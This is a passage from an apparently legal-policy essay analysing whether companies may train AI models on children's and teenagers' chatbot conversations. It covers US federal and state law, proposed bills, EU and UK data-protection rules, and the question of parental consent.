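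A model's leak of children's information may be a security failure even if it is not a disclosure. The company must have reasonable procedures to protect the confidentiality of children's information, assess the risks at least once a year, and regularly test its safeguards, so a company that trains on children's chats should probably test whether its model repeats them.

The same problem arises if the company sells the model. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that Character.AI's models and training datasets are among the assets for sale, and wants the court to pause the sale until it can establish how the company built the models. A buyer who holds the weights can search for memorised text indefinitely, without the limits that a public chatbot imposes. Whether transferring such a model discloses the text inside it is also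 unsettled.

### Consent from a school

FTC guidance lets a school consent in the parents' place, so a teacher who wants a class of nine-year-olds to use a maths chatbot doesn't have to wait for every parent to respond. The school can do this only if the company uses the children's information for the school's educational purposes and for no other commercial purpose. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC said that a company relying on this permission may use the data only to provide the service the school requested.

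That would seem to exclude training a general model for sale. Training that improves the maths chatbot is harder to judge. In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding school consent to the rule, with a definition that would have let companies develop and improve the specific service a school had authorised. It left the proposal out of the 2025 amendments to avoid a conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning to its own rules on student records. The FTC said it would continue to enforce COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. A company that trains on pupils' chats to improve a school product therefore cannot rely on the wording of the 2024 draft.

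Parents may not know what a school has agreed to. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University warned at an FTC forum that schools and parents lack clear information about how education companies obtain consent, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The main enforcement case is the FTC's 2023 action against Edmodo, an online classroom service. The FTC alleged that Edmodo had used pupils' data for advertising, which a school cannot authorise. It also alleged that Edmodo's terms made schools responsible for complying with COPPA, and that the company left schools to obtain parents' consent without giving them the information they needed. Edmodo settled under an order that set a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. The order barred Edmodo from using schools as go-betweens for parental consent and required it to delete models and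 algorithms built with children's data collected without permission from a parent or school.

Because Edmodo settled, no court ruled on the FTC's interpretation after hearing both sides, and the order binds only Edmodo. The order shows that the FTC is willing to demand the destruction of models. But the case concerned the misuse of data for advertising, and it did not decide whether a school can authorise a company to train a chatbot on pupils' conversations.

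### FTC action in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots, which are designed to act like a friend or confidant. Most of the questions concerned harm to children and teenagers, but the FTC also asked how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders to gather evidence and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

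Around the same time, the agency brought several cases over children's data. According to the FTC, a federal judge approved a $10 million settlement with Disney in December 2025 over allegations that the company had allowed data to be collected, without parents' consent, from children watching its YouTube videos. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Wrestle With Federal, State Rules on Kids’ Privacy* notes that the agency also took action against Apitor, a maker of robot toys. The FTC alleged that Apitor's app let another company's software collect children's locations without consent. Although the case did not involve training on conversations, it is relevant to talking toys because the FTC treated the toymaker as responsible for what outside software does with a child's data.

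In the largest recent case, TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million to settle claims that it had violated children's privacy law (CBS News, *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims it violated children's online privacy laws*). But in September a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled TikTok's earlier agreement with the FTC (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy*, 2026). In October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, but over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

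The FTC's main new guidance of 2026 is a policy statement on data collected to verify age. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the statement strictly limits what the data can be used for and requires prompt deletion. A company that relies on the statement could not add children's selfies from an age check to a training dataset.

McDermott expects the FTC to propose further changes to the rule, perhaps to its ban on indefinite retention. New AI-specific rules look less likely. Coyer (2026), in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking*, quotes Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's head of consumer protection, as saying that children's privacy will "play a big role in our enforcement docket". If the FTC takes a position on companies that train on their own child users' chats, it will therefore probably do so by bringing a case against one.

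## Laws that forbid training or demand special permission

Under COPPA, a parent may have to accept a company's own training on a child's chats as part of a single consent to the whole service. Lawmakers can prevent this by forbidding the training even with consent, or by requiring separate permission for it, which the family can refuse and still use the service. The laws and proposals below take one of these approaches or something in between.

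| Law or proposal | Who is protected | Rule on training | Main exemptions | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1159 | Pupils and college students using educational services | Forbidden with identifiable data | De-identified data; perhaps improving the company's own service | The state; students and parents who can show damage | 1 January 2027; colleges 1 July 2027 |
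| California SB 1119 | Under-18s on companion chatbots that admit them | Not named, but use must be necessary for a listed purpose | Safety, security, legal compliance | Public prosecutors | 1 July 2027 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (U.S. Senate bill) | Under-18s whom the company knows to be minors | Forbidden | Finding and addressing risks of harm | FTC and state attorneys general | Not law |
| New York Child Data Protection Act | Under-18s | Separate consent from ages 13 to 17; COPPA below 13 | Strictly necessary purposes | State attorney general | 20 June 2025 |
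| China's rules on human-like AI (December 2025 draft) | All users | Separate consent | Where other laws provide otherwise | Regulators | Not set in the draft |
| India's data protection act and rules | Under-18s | Not named, but a parent must consent | Some uses by schools and health services | Data Protection Board | May 2027 |

### California's ban for school services

AB 1159 applies to companies that know their product is used for school purposes and that designed or marketed it for that use. *Tech companies are selling kids' data* (Echelman, 2026) names Canvas and Duolingo as part of the industry. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026) bars these companies from knowingly using pupils' identifiable information, including documents, messages and voice recordings, to train generative AI or develop any AI system. Protection depends on enrolment, so companies do not have to work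 out anyone's age. The ban has no exception for consent.

In California's bill AB 1159, "train" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning a model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 1159* (2026). A company might therefore break the law by running pupils' identifiable chats through a new model just to see whether it gave dangerous answers, even if the test didn't change the model's weights.

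Earlier versions of the bill allowed training that furthered school purposes and benefited the school. The version history in CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026) shows that an amendment removed this exception from the bill's official summary. The California Senate Committee on Education's June analysis, *AB 1159* (2026), still described the exception, even though it covered a later version of the bill. The enacted law has no school-purpose exception to its training ban, but it keeps one for its ban on profiling pupils.

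The ban is less certain because, under another clause, the law's restrictions do not stop a company from using information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own service. If a maths chatbot keeps misunderstanding a common mistake with fractions, for example, the company could argue that fine-tuning it on chats in which nine-year-olds made that mistake improves its service. On that reading, the ban would still stop the company from using the chats to build an unrelated product.

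The ban probably prevails. It would be strange for the legislature to remove an exception for training that benefits schools but let companies do the same training by calling it an improvement. Courts also tend to prefer a specific rule to a general one. But a court could still take the improvement clause seriously, because the legislature kept it in the 2014 student privacy law that AB 1159 amends and repeated it in the new chapter on college students, alongside an identical training ban. A cautious company would study pupils' chats to diagnose the fault but use other data to fix it.

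De-identified chats are a safer option because the law lets companies use them to improve educational products. Under the strict definition, nobody may reasonably be able to link the information to a pupil, a household or a school, so the Larkmoor goalkeeper's message would fail because it names his school. The company must also let the school review its de-identification process before it uses the data. A school that reviews the process can block the use, but no school has to review it, and a small district without a data specialist probably never will.

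A pupil who suffers actual damages, or the pupil's parent, can sue for an injunction and for those damages or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. They must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. These rules suit training poorly, because it is hard to show what a pupil lost when a company trained on her essay, and just as hard to say what would correct it. Still, families gain a right to sue that they lacked before. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026), a statement by the advocacy group behind the bill, reports only one public enforcement action in the previous decade.

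AB 1159 does not cover general services that are not designed or marketed for schools, even if pupils can log in with a school account. A pupil who pastes her history essay into the ordinary version of ChatGPT would have to rely on SB 1119 for protection.

### Does "maintain" allow training?

SB 1119 covers companion chatbots, which in California can include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Section 21813 does not mention training, but it forbids operators to sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, operators may use or share that information only as necessary to "provide or maintain a product or service requested by the child user", to protect safety, security or the integrity of the service, to comply with the law, or to defend legal claims.

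A company could argue that it has to keep training a chatbot to maintain it, because slang, school syllabuses and world events change. But it would have to show that it needs the child's own chats for this. Google offers Gemini to under-13s and has promised not to train on their activity, which suggests that a chatbot can work without such training. AB 1159, which the governor signed on the same day, also counts against the company because it lists "developing" and "improving" separately from "maintaining". Listing them separately would be pointless if maintaining a service already included improving it.

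The bill's history is less helpful. An earlier version barred every use it did not expressly authorise, which business groups called a "de facto blanket prohibition", according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1119. The enacted version has the list of permitted purposes instead. It lacks the express ban on training on children's conversations that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had requested. Legislators may have rejected that idea or thought the list already dealt with it.

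SB 1119 therefore probably stops a company from using children's identifiable chats to build its next general model, but lets it use some of them to train a system that detects danger. Using chats to repair a model is harder to classify. If a chatbot misunderstood only young children, their chats might be the best evidence of the fault, and fixing it would closely resemble maintenance.

Section 21813 binds only operators that allow children to use their chatbots. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, so the section probably does not govern what Anthropic does with the chats of a 15-year-old who gets past its checks.

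Only public prosecutors can enforce the data limits. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently trained on the chats of 100,000 children could face a penalty of up to $500 million. Children and parents can sue over some of SB 1119's safety duties, but not over section 21813.

### The Senate's proposed ban

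Section 5(c) of the Youth AI Privacy Act, a pending U.S. Senate bill, would bar a company that offers a chatbot from training on a known minor's personal data or transferring the data to anyone else for training. Parents could not waive this ban, but another provision would let them allow a chatbot to draw on a conversation for up to 30 days instead of three.

Section 5(d) adds that the company could use whatever a minor types, says or uploads only to produce replies and to find or address risks of harm. This may close the de-identification route that California leaves open, because the definition of input does not depend on whether anyone can trace it to the minor. A company could answer that the bill defines "process" only in relation to personal data, so a court would probably have to settle the point.

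The training ban applies to "deployers", the companies that make a chatbot available to users, and does not mention developers. Suppose the owner of Rexy, the dinosaur chatbot, sends Leo's messages to an outside developer only to get replies, and the developer then trains on them. The ban might cover neither company, because Rexy's owner did not transfer the messages for training and the developer may not be a deployer. Congress could easily close this gap by adding developers to the training ban, since the bill's advertising ban already names both deployers and developers.

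### Separate permission in New York, China and India

New York's Child Data Protection Act does not mention AI training either, but it probably covers most of it. The act applies to services aimed at minors and to users whom a company actually knows to be minors. A company may process a teenager's data without permission only if strictly necessary for a listed purpose. The list includes internal business operations, but the act expressly excludes research and development from them. The list also includes providing or maintaining a product that the teenager requested, which is nearly the wording of SB 1119. Excluding research and development from one purpose would make little sense if companies could then justify it as maintenance, and a California court might find that reasoning useful.

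For anything else, the company needs the teenager's informed consent. It must ask for consent separately, explain that the processing is not strictly necessary and make refusal the most prominent option. A teenager who refuses can keep using the service. A training setting that is on by default would not meet these conditions.

New York follows COPPA for children under 13, so a company that trains its own model may need separate consent from a 13-year-old but only a parent's general consent for a 12-year-old.

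In June 2026 New York's legislature also passed a chatbot bill and sent it to the governor, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The bill would restrict how chatbots use personal matters that a minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier, but has no general ban on training. However, the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) would let the attorney general seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

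China's draft rules on human-like AI services would require a provider to get a user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations or sensitive personal information. This would apply to adults too, so the provider would need consent whatever the user's age, but age would still affect who must give it. China's general privacy law requires a parent or guardian to consent for a child under 14, while the draft is less clear about who should consent for a 15-year-old. The final text may differ.

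India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 sets the age for parental consent much higher, at 18. It also bans behavioural monitoring of children and any processing likely to harm their well-being. Analysing a boy's chats to build a profile of him would probably break the ban on monitoring, but ordinary training on millions of conversations probably would not. Consent covers only the data needed for the purpose stated in the request, so a mother who agrees that her son may use a chatbot has probably not agreed to training. The act also requires consent to be "unconditional", which may prevent a company from making training a condition of using the service.

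### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that minors cannot judge what training involves, that parents cannot judge it for them, and that training is hard to undo.

The claim about minors is strongest for young children. An eight-year-old talking to a dinosaur chatbot is probably not thinking about what the company that runs it does with his words. According to the Senate bill's findings, minors are also especially likely to mistake a chatbot for a person and tell it private things. But adults often don't understand training well either, and a 17-year-old may understand it as well as most of them do. If poor understanding justifies a ban, it seems to justify one for everybody, and EFF would prefer the same limits for all users. Supporters of protecting only minors need to point to some difference, such as how freely children confide or how many years a leak could affect them.

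Parents usually know more than their children about companies but less about the conversations. A parent with a linked ChatGPT account decides about training without seeing the chats. Families have even less control at school because, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse points out, students have to use whatever platform a course requires. The case for a ban is therefore stronger in schools than at home, where a parent can more easily refuse. Some parents have good reasons to agree to training. The father of a girl with a stammer might want speech software to learn from voices like hers. AB 1159 would not let him authorise her school's reading app to train on her recordings. It does not stop pupils from downloading their own work, though, so the family might be able to give copies to a research project.

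Privacy Rights Clearinghouse calls training the most permanent use of student data and writes that "there is no getting it back". This is somewhat overstated, because a developer can retrain or retire a model, and one chat may leave no trace that anyone could find. But companies rarely retrain a model for one family. Anthropic, for example, leaves withdrawn chats in the models it has already trained. The claim is more convincing if it means that a company usually cannot assure a particular family that nothing of their child's conversation remains.

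Even if all of this is true, it does not by itself justify a ban. Adults make many decisions for children that the children cannot judge or reverse, such as where they go to school, and we accept this when it serves the children's interests. Supporters of a ban must also show that training mainly serves other people's interests. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse tries to do this by comparing training with targeted advertising and the sale of data, which California already restricts for pupils. The comparison works well when a school essay ends up in a model sold to banks, but badly when training makes a chatbot safer for other children. The case for a ban therefore depends partly on what children would lose.

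### What children would lose

The clearest evidence that children's conversations are valuable for training concerns speech. Most speech recognisers are trained mainly on adults, and children have higher voices and less regular pronunciation. In *Kid-Whisper*, Attia and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on recordings of American schoolchildren talking to a science tutor. On test recordings from the same collection, the medium-sized model's error rate fell from 13.2% of words to 8.6%. The recordings came from a research collection, so the result does not show that a company has to take children's speech from its customers.

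A complete ban on training with children's chats may also make safety classifiers less accurate. *YouthSafe* (Yu et al., 2025) tested widely used moderation models on 12,449 snippets of conversation and found that the models often missed risks particular to young people, such as grooming and emotional over-reliance. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 of the chats minors have with a service each month contain signs of serious self-harm. A classifier that catches 80% of them misses 2,000. If training on children's chats raised that rate to 90%, it would miss 1,000, so a ban would mean missing 1,000 more of these chats every month. Nobody has published a good estimate of the real difference.

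There is less evidence that training on children's chats would make answers more suitable for them. It might, because reviewers could see where an explanation of photosynthesis confused a ten-year-old and write a better one. But children may also give a thumbs-up to flattery or to answers that do their homework for them. Teachers could write useful examples without seeing any child's private messages.

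The College Board, which runs the SAT, objected that AB 1159 would effectively deny California's students educational tools with AI features. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was unconvinced, because companies can still train on de-identified data. The committee's analysis also quotes Privacy Rights Clearinghouse as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google already promise not to train on data from their educational products. If so, the ban would change little for them, but it may be harder on a small company that cannot afford to recruit families and pay them for recordings.

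Paid volunteers are a good substitute for tasks such as reading a story aloud, which a child can do for a researcher much as she would at home. But she is much less likely to tell a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself if she knows that researchers are listening, so the data that matter most for safety are also the hardest to collect from volunteers.

### Would a safety exception be enough?

The Senate bill would let a company process minors' data for the "express purpose" of testing for and identifying risks of harm, or addressing risks it has identified. A company that found its self-harm classifier missed a new slang term could train the classifier on chats containing that term. This exception addresses the most serious drawback of a ban, but it would do little for speech recognition unless misheard words count as harm.

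The bill does not define harm, so it is unclear whether training to correct wrong answers qualifies. A wrong answer about a dose of medicine clearly creates a risk of harm. A company could say the same of a wrong answer in algebra, which might lower a pupil's grade, and then almost any improvement would qualify. The company must identify a risk before training, which stops it from training on everything just in case, but it decides which risks to identify.

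The exception could also cover training the main chatbot, for example if a company fine-tunes it on distressed teenagers' chats so that it responds better to such teenagers. This would address an identified risk, but it would also change the weights of a product the company sells to everyone, and nobody can neatly separate the safety improvement from the other changes. The company would also be training on some of the most private conversations it holds.

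In another respect, the exception may be too narrow. It permits a company to "process" the data but does not mention transferring it, so a small company might be unable to send chats to a specialist that could build a better classifier.

Congress could limit the exception to separate detection systems that do not generate text, and require companies to record which chats they used and why. In the invented example, a company that trained on the 10,000 serious chats, plus ten ordinary chats for each serious one, would use 110,000 of 10 million, or 1.1%. But the most useful examples are the ones the current classifier misses, so reviewers would have to look for them among ordinary chats. Even a narrow exception would therefore expose the conversations of some children who were never at risk.

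## European and British law: training without consent

New York's law makes a company ask a teenager separately before it trains on their chats, but in Europe a company might not have to ask anyone. The GDPR requires one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or the company's legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, set out how these grounds apply to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The GDPR ranks no ground above the others, and each company has to identify the right one for what it does.

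A company can rely on different legal grounds for different uses of the same message. Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, told Italy's regulator that it answered users' messages under its contract with them and developed its model under legitimate interests. The contract would be a poor ground for training, because the chatbot has already answered the message by the time training begins. Legitimate interests suits companies better because users don't have to agree in advance. A user can object later under Article 21, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

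### The three-step test

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a test with three steps:

1. **A lawful interest.** The company must state its interest clearly, and the interest must be real and current. A commercial interest can qualify.
2. **Necessity.** Training must serve that interest, and no equally effective method may intrude less on people's privacy.
3. **Balancing.** The interests and rights of the people whose data the company uses must not override its own.

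Under Article 6 of the GDPR, people's interests may override the company's at the third step, "in particular where the data subject is a child". This wording gives a child's interests extra weight but does not specify how much, and it does not forbid companies from relying on legitimate interests to use children's data. The GDPR doesn't define "child", but regulators generally take it to mean anyone under 18.

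Ireland's regulator, which supervises many large American technology companies, asked the EDPB for the Opinion in September 2024. The Opinion accepts that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model without explicit consent, as Euronews (2024) reported. For the balancing step, the EDPB tells regulators to consider people's interests and how the training affects them, according to the legal scholar Velli (2024). Regulators should also consider what people could reasonably expect, which depends on whether the data was public, how the person is connected to the company, and what the privacy settings offered. Safeguards such as removing identifying details or offering an opt-out before training can tip the balance towards the company. The Opinion leaves each case to the regulators and does not work through an example about children's chats.

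### A teenager's homework

Suppose Nora, a 15-year-old in Dublin, asks a general-purpose chatbot why leaves are green and then complains that the answer makes no sense. The company that runs the chatbot trains on users' chats unless they opt out.

The company would pass the first step easily, because it wants to improve its chatbot and is already doing so. Necessity is harder to show, and the company has the burden of proof. If minors wrote 5% of its chats, it could drop those and still train on the other 95%, along with textbooks and examples written by teachers. A company that sold a science tutor for teenagers would have a better argument, because it would need to know what confuses them.

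In the balancing step, the company could argue that it removes names, that Nora could have opted out, and that a question about leaves reveals almost nothing about her. But a 15-year-old asking for help with biology probably doesn't expect a company to use her words to build a product for strangers, and Nora may never have seen the opt-out setting. The company would have a reasonable case if it told her plainly before training began and made refusal easy, but it would probably lose if it mentioned training only in a long privacy policy.

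### A teenager's self-harm

A week later, Nora tells the same chatbot that she has been cutting herself. The balance now shifts heavily towards her, because a leak could hurt her badly and she wrote the message to get help. Whatever the balance, Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and certain other sensitive matters unless a listed exception applies. The company needs such an exception as well as a legal ground, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions.

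The exceptions include explicit consent, information that the person has "manifestly made public", and reasons of substantial public interest set out in EU or national law. The second does not cover a private chat. Luka told the Italian regulator that users who volunteered sensitive details had given explicit consent by doing so. This is unconvincing, because a girl who tells a chatbot that she hurts herself has not agreed to the use of her words for training. The regulator made no finding on the point in its final decision.

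The rule also applies to safety research. A company building a better self-harm detector would have a stronger interest than one building a more popular chatbot, and it could more easily show that it needed messages like Nora's. But it would still need her explicit consent or a law permitting this kind of work.

Article 9 may also apply to the homework chats. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats information as health data if someone could infer a person's health from it. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that if a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive items, the ban covers the whole set even if it contains only one such item. If one homework chat in 1,000 mentioned a condition such as epilepsy, a set of 10,000 would contain about ten. The company could filter for these chats but would miss some. Read literally, Article 9 would forbid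 most training on large collections of chats, including adults' chats. The Opinion does not resolve this because it excludes sensitive data from its analysis.

### Meta and the children in adults' posts

Meta announced that it would train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe, and on their conversations with its AI. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from using the posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta began training on public user data four days later, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

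The court applied the three steps in its judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published. It accepted Meta's interest in a chatbot adapted to regional habits. The consumer organisation argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only users' conversations with its AI, but the court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. In the balancing step, it gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta removed some identifying details and that users could object. It found that users could have expected this use only for posts made from 26 June 2024, when Meta had originally planned to start training. For older posts, it relied mainly on the opt-out.

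Meta excluded minors' accounts, but adults post about children too. If a father posts a photograph of his daughter in hospital, only he can object to Meta's use of it or make the post private. Pages run by schools and nurseries have no opt-out. The court acknowledged these gaps and said it had taken the protection of minors into account, but it considered the intrusion on such third parties fairly slight, partly because details that appear only once are likely to get lost in so much data.

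That reasoning is less convincing for private chats. Nora's messages were never public, and neither is what a father tells a chatbot about his daughter's epilepsy, so the court's main reason for finding little intrusion doesn't apply to either. The court also did not approve training on Meta's AI chats, because the consumer organisation had limited its request to the posts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, whom the court heard, took a view that would also help Nora. He saw a fundamental difference between using people's data to improve an existing service, which they might expect, and using it to develop a separate AI model for everyone.

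The court accepted that Meta's dataset would contain some sensitive data. It held that people who post about their own health have made that information public, but that nobody can do this for someone else. For the daughter in the photograph, it decided that the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data, an idea it took from a Court of Justice ruling on search engines. The judges were not entirely sure of this point, as heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes, and said it might have to go to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

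They had reason to hesitate, because a child is unlikely to ask Meta to remove a photograph from a dataset she has never heard of, and the court itself accepted that deletion after training is possible only to a limited extent. The ruling also covers only companies that collect sensitive data without looking for it. A company that collected Nora's message along with millions of others might therefore be able to rely on it, but one that selected her message to train a self-harm detector could not.

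The Cologne judgment is final, but the parties can still bring full proceedings, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The court made only a summary assessment because the case was urgent. Ireland's regulator had also let the training go ahead, on condition that Meta report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

### What Article 8 covers

Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent as its legal ground for processing the child's data. The child can then consent alone from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by national law, which may not be below 13. For a younger child, a parent must give or authorise consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify this. The age is 16 in Germany and Ireland, 15 in France, 14 in Italy and 13 in Belgium.

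If the company asks for consent to train on Nora's homework chats, it needs a parent's agreement in Dublin, whereas in Brussels Nora could agree for herself, though whether she understands training well enough to do so is a separate question. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it needs neither agreement but must pass the balancing test. Companies therefore have a practical reason to avoid consent, since they then don't have to find and verify parents. For the self-harm message, a company that wanted explicit consent would normally use consent as its legal ground too, so Article 8's rules on children's consent would apply again.

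### Italy's cases against Replika and OpenAI

In February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop using Italian users' data for Replika. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025) gives its full findings and describes the service as it stood at the time of that order. Replika asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but not their age. It did not block users who said they were minors.

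Luka trained its model on users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "offensive", together with short pieces of the surrounding conversation. It said it first removed names and other identifiers, and that the result could not be linked to anyone. Its privacy policy gave no legal ground for this training. Luka named legitimate interests as the ground in a separate assessment, but the assessment was undated and did not cover the three steps required to rely on that ground.

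The Garante found that Luka had not identified its legal grounds, properly informed users or checked their ages. It dropped a further charge about minors' consent, which rested partly on Article 8, because Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so did not need a legal ground for serving them. That seems generous, since Luka had let minors use the service. But the Garante still faulted Luka for not checking ages, reasoning that a service for adults had no need to collect children's data.

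The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release, *AI*. The press release lists Luka's court challenge to the decision as pending. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify training the model, and it opened a new investigation into how Luka trained it.

The Garante's case against OpenAI dealt with training more directly, but it failed. In November 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained the models behind ChatGPT without first identifying a legal ground, had given people too little information, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not reported a data breach to the authority.

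The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in a European country deals mainly with that country's regulator in cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator.

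The court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. The annulment cancelled the fine but does not show that OpenAI had a valid ground for training. A Cross-Border Data Forum commentary questioned the size of the fine but described the findings as hard to contest. Under Italian law, such a judgment can be challenged only on points of law, before the Court of Cassation.

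### Italy's rule for under-14s

Italy has since passed Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025. It requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI and before a company processes the child's personal data as a result. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 can consent to that processing themselves if the information they receive is easy to find and understand.

This looks stricter than Article 8, because the wording for under-14s applies whatever legal ground a company has chosen. A company that relied on legitimate interests to train on an Italian 13-year-old's chats would apparently still need a parent's consent. The company could argue that one country cannot add a condition to a ground that EU law already defines, and the Italian law does provide that it operates in accordance with the GDPR. The law is also unclear on whether a parent can let a child use a chatbot but refuse training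 on the child's chats.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's three-step test and its warning about children, and its Data Protection Act 2018 set the age for consent at 13. It also has the Children's Code, a set of 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if not aimed at them. The regulator and the courts must take the code into account, although it is not itself binding law.

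Under one of the standards, a service should collect and keep only the data it needs for the parts of the service in which a child is "actively and knowingly engaged", and should give children separate choices about the other parts. A teenager who asks for help with an essay is not knowingly taking part in training, so this standard seems to call for a separate choice about training. Another standard requires high-privacy settings by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for different ones. OpenAI allows training by default for teenagers with linked accounts, which would be hard to reconcile with the code.

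The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts some of this thinking into legislation. When designing how they handle data, online services that children are likely to use must consider how best to protect and support them. They must also consider that children may be less aware of the risks and that their needs vary with age. The act doesn't mention training on children's chats, so a company could consider all this and still decide to train on them.

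The act also creates a list of "recognised legitimate interests", for which a company can skip the balancing step. The list includes safeguarding people under 18 but not ordinary commercial training. A company could argue that it needs teenagers' messages about self-harm to build a detector that protects teenagers. Because the messages concern health, it would also need an exception to the ban on using sensitive data. British law has one for safeguarding children, which can apply when a company cannot reasonably be expected to obtain consent. The argument might fail, because that exception more obviously covers helping a particular child in danger than training a model to help others later. But the argument has a clearer basis in British law than in the GDPR alone.

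The act's definition of scientific research includes commercial research, and AI developers may try to rely on it. Relying on it would relax some rules about reusing data, but a developer would still need a legal ground for training.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to mention AI training expressly, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026. Under a new Article 88bis, companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interests (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Companies often rely on this ground already, but its use for training has been legally contested.

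The privacy group noyb sees the Council's text as a far bigger change. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that a company's interest in AI would generally override people's rights, including for chats they wrote decades ago. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the plan "digital expropriation". The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' duty to provide safeguards, but noyb replies that both already exist.

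For minors, much depends on how courts would read the new article's reference to Article 6. If the reference brings in the whole three-step test, including the warning about children, Nora's position would hardly change. If courts decided that the new article had already decided the balance in companies' favour, she would rely mostly on her right to object, which she may not know she has. The Commission's draft was more explicit, repeating the warning about children and giving people an unconditional right to object to training, whereas under Article 21 a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons.

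The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training despite a company's efforts to keep it out. The exception would largely solve the problem of the ten homework chats that mention a health condition, but it would not cover a company that deliberately collected messages about self-harm, even to build a detector.

None of this is law yet, although a separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, took effect in July 2026. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position on the data rules in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

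## Can a parent consent for the child?

When a company needs consent to train on a young child's chats, the law usually lets a parent give it. But that consent may not justify the training, because the parent might not understand what the company will do or might have no right to make that decision for the child.

### What valid consent requires

To consent, a person must know what they are agreeing to, agree to that particular thing rather than to everything at once, be free to refuse, and be able to change their mind later. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) sets similar conditions for disclosures to third parties. A parent's consent must be "freely given, informed, specific", and companies may not obtain it by misleading, manipulating or coercing the parent.

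When one person decides for another, they must also have authority over the matter and use it in the other person's interest. The philosophical essay *Special Agents* points out that parents' power over children would count as oppression if anyone held it over adults, so that power needs a justification. The essay pairs it with a duty to promote the child's interests and protect the child's rights. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child similarly makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes. This wording allows other people's interests to count too.

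Amusement may be reason enough for a man to let a company train on his own diary, but it is a poor reason to hand over his daughter's. Parents' authority also has legal limits. The state already intervenes when parents harm children offline, and Steinberg (2026) argues that it should also intervene when parents exploit them online.

### Testing a parent's consent to training

Suppose the owner of Rexy, the dinosaur chatbot, asks eight-year-old Leo's mother for permission to train on everything he tells Rexy. She agrees before he has typed a word, so she cannot know what he will say, and it may well include secrets. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, surveyed more than 1,000 people aged 9 to 17 in 2025, and 29% had asked a chatbot for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic, according to Education Week (2026).

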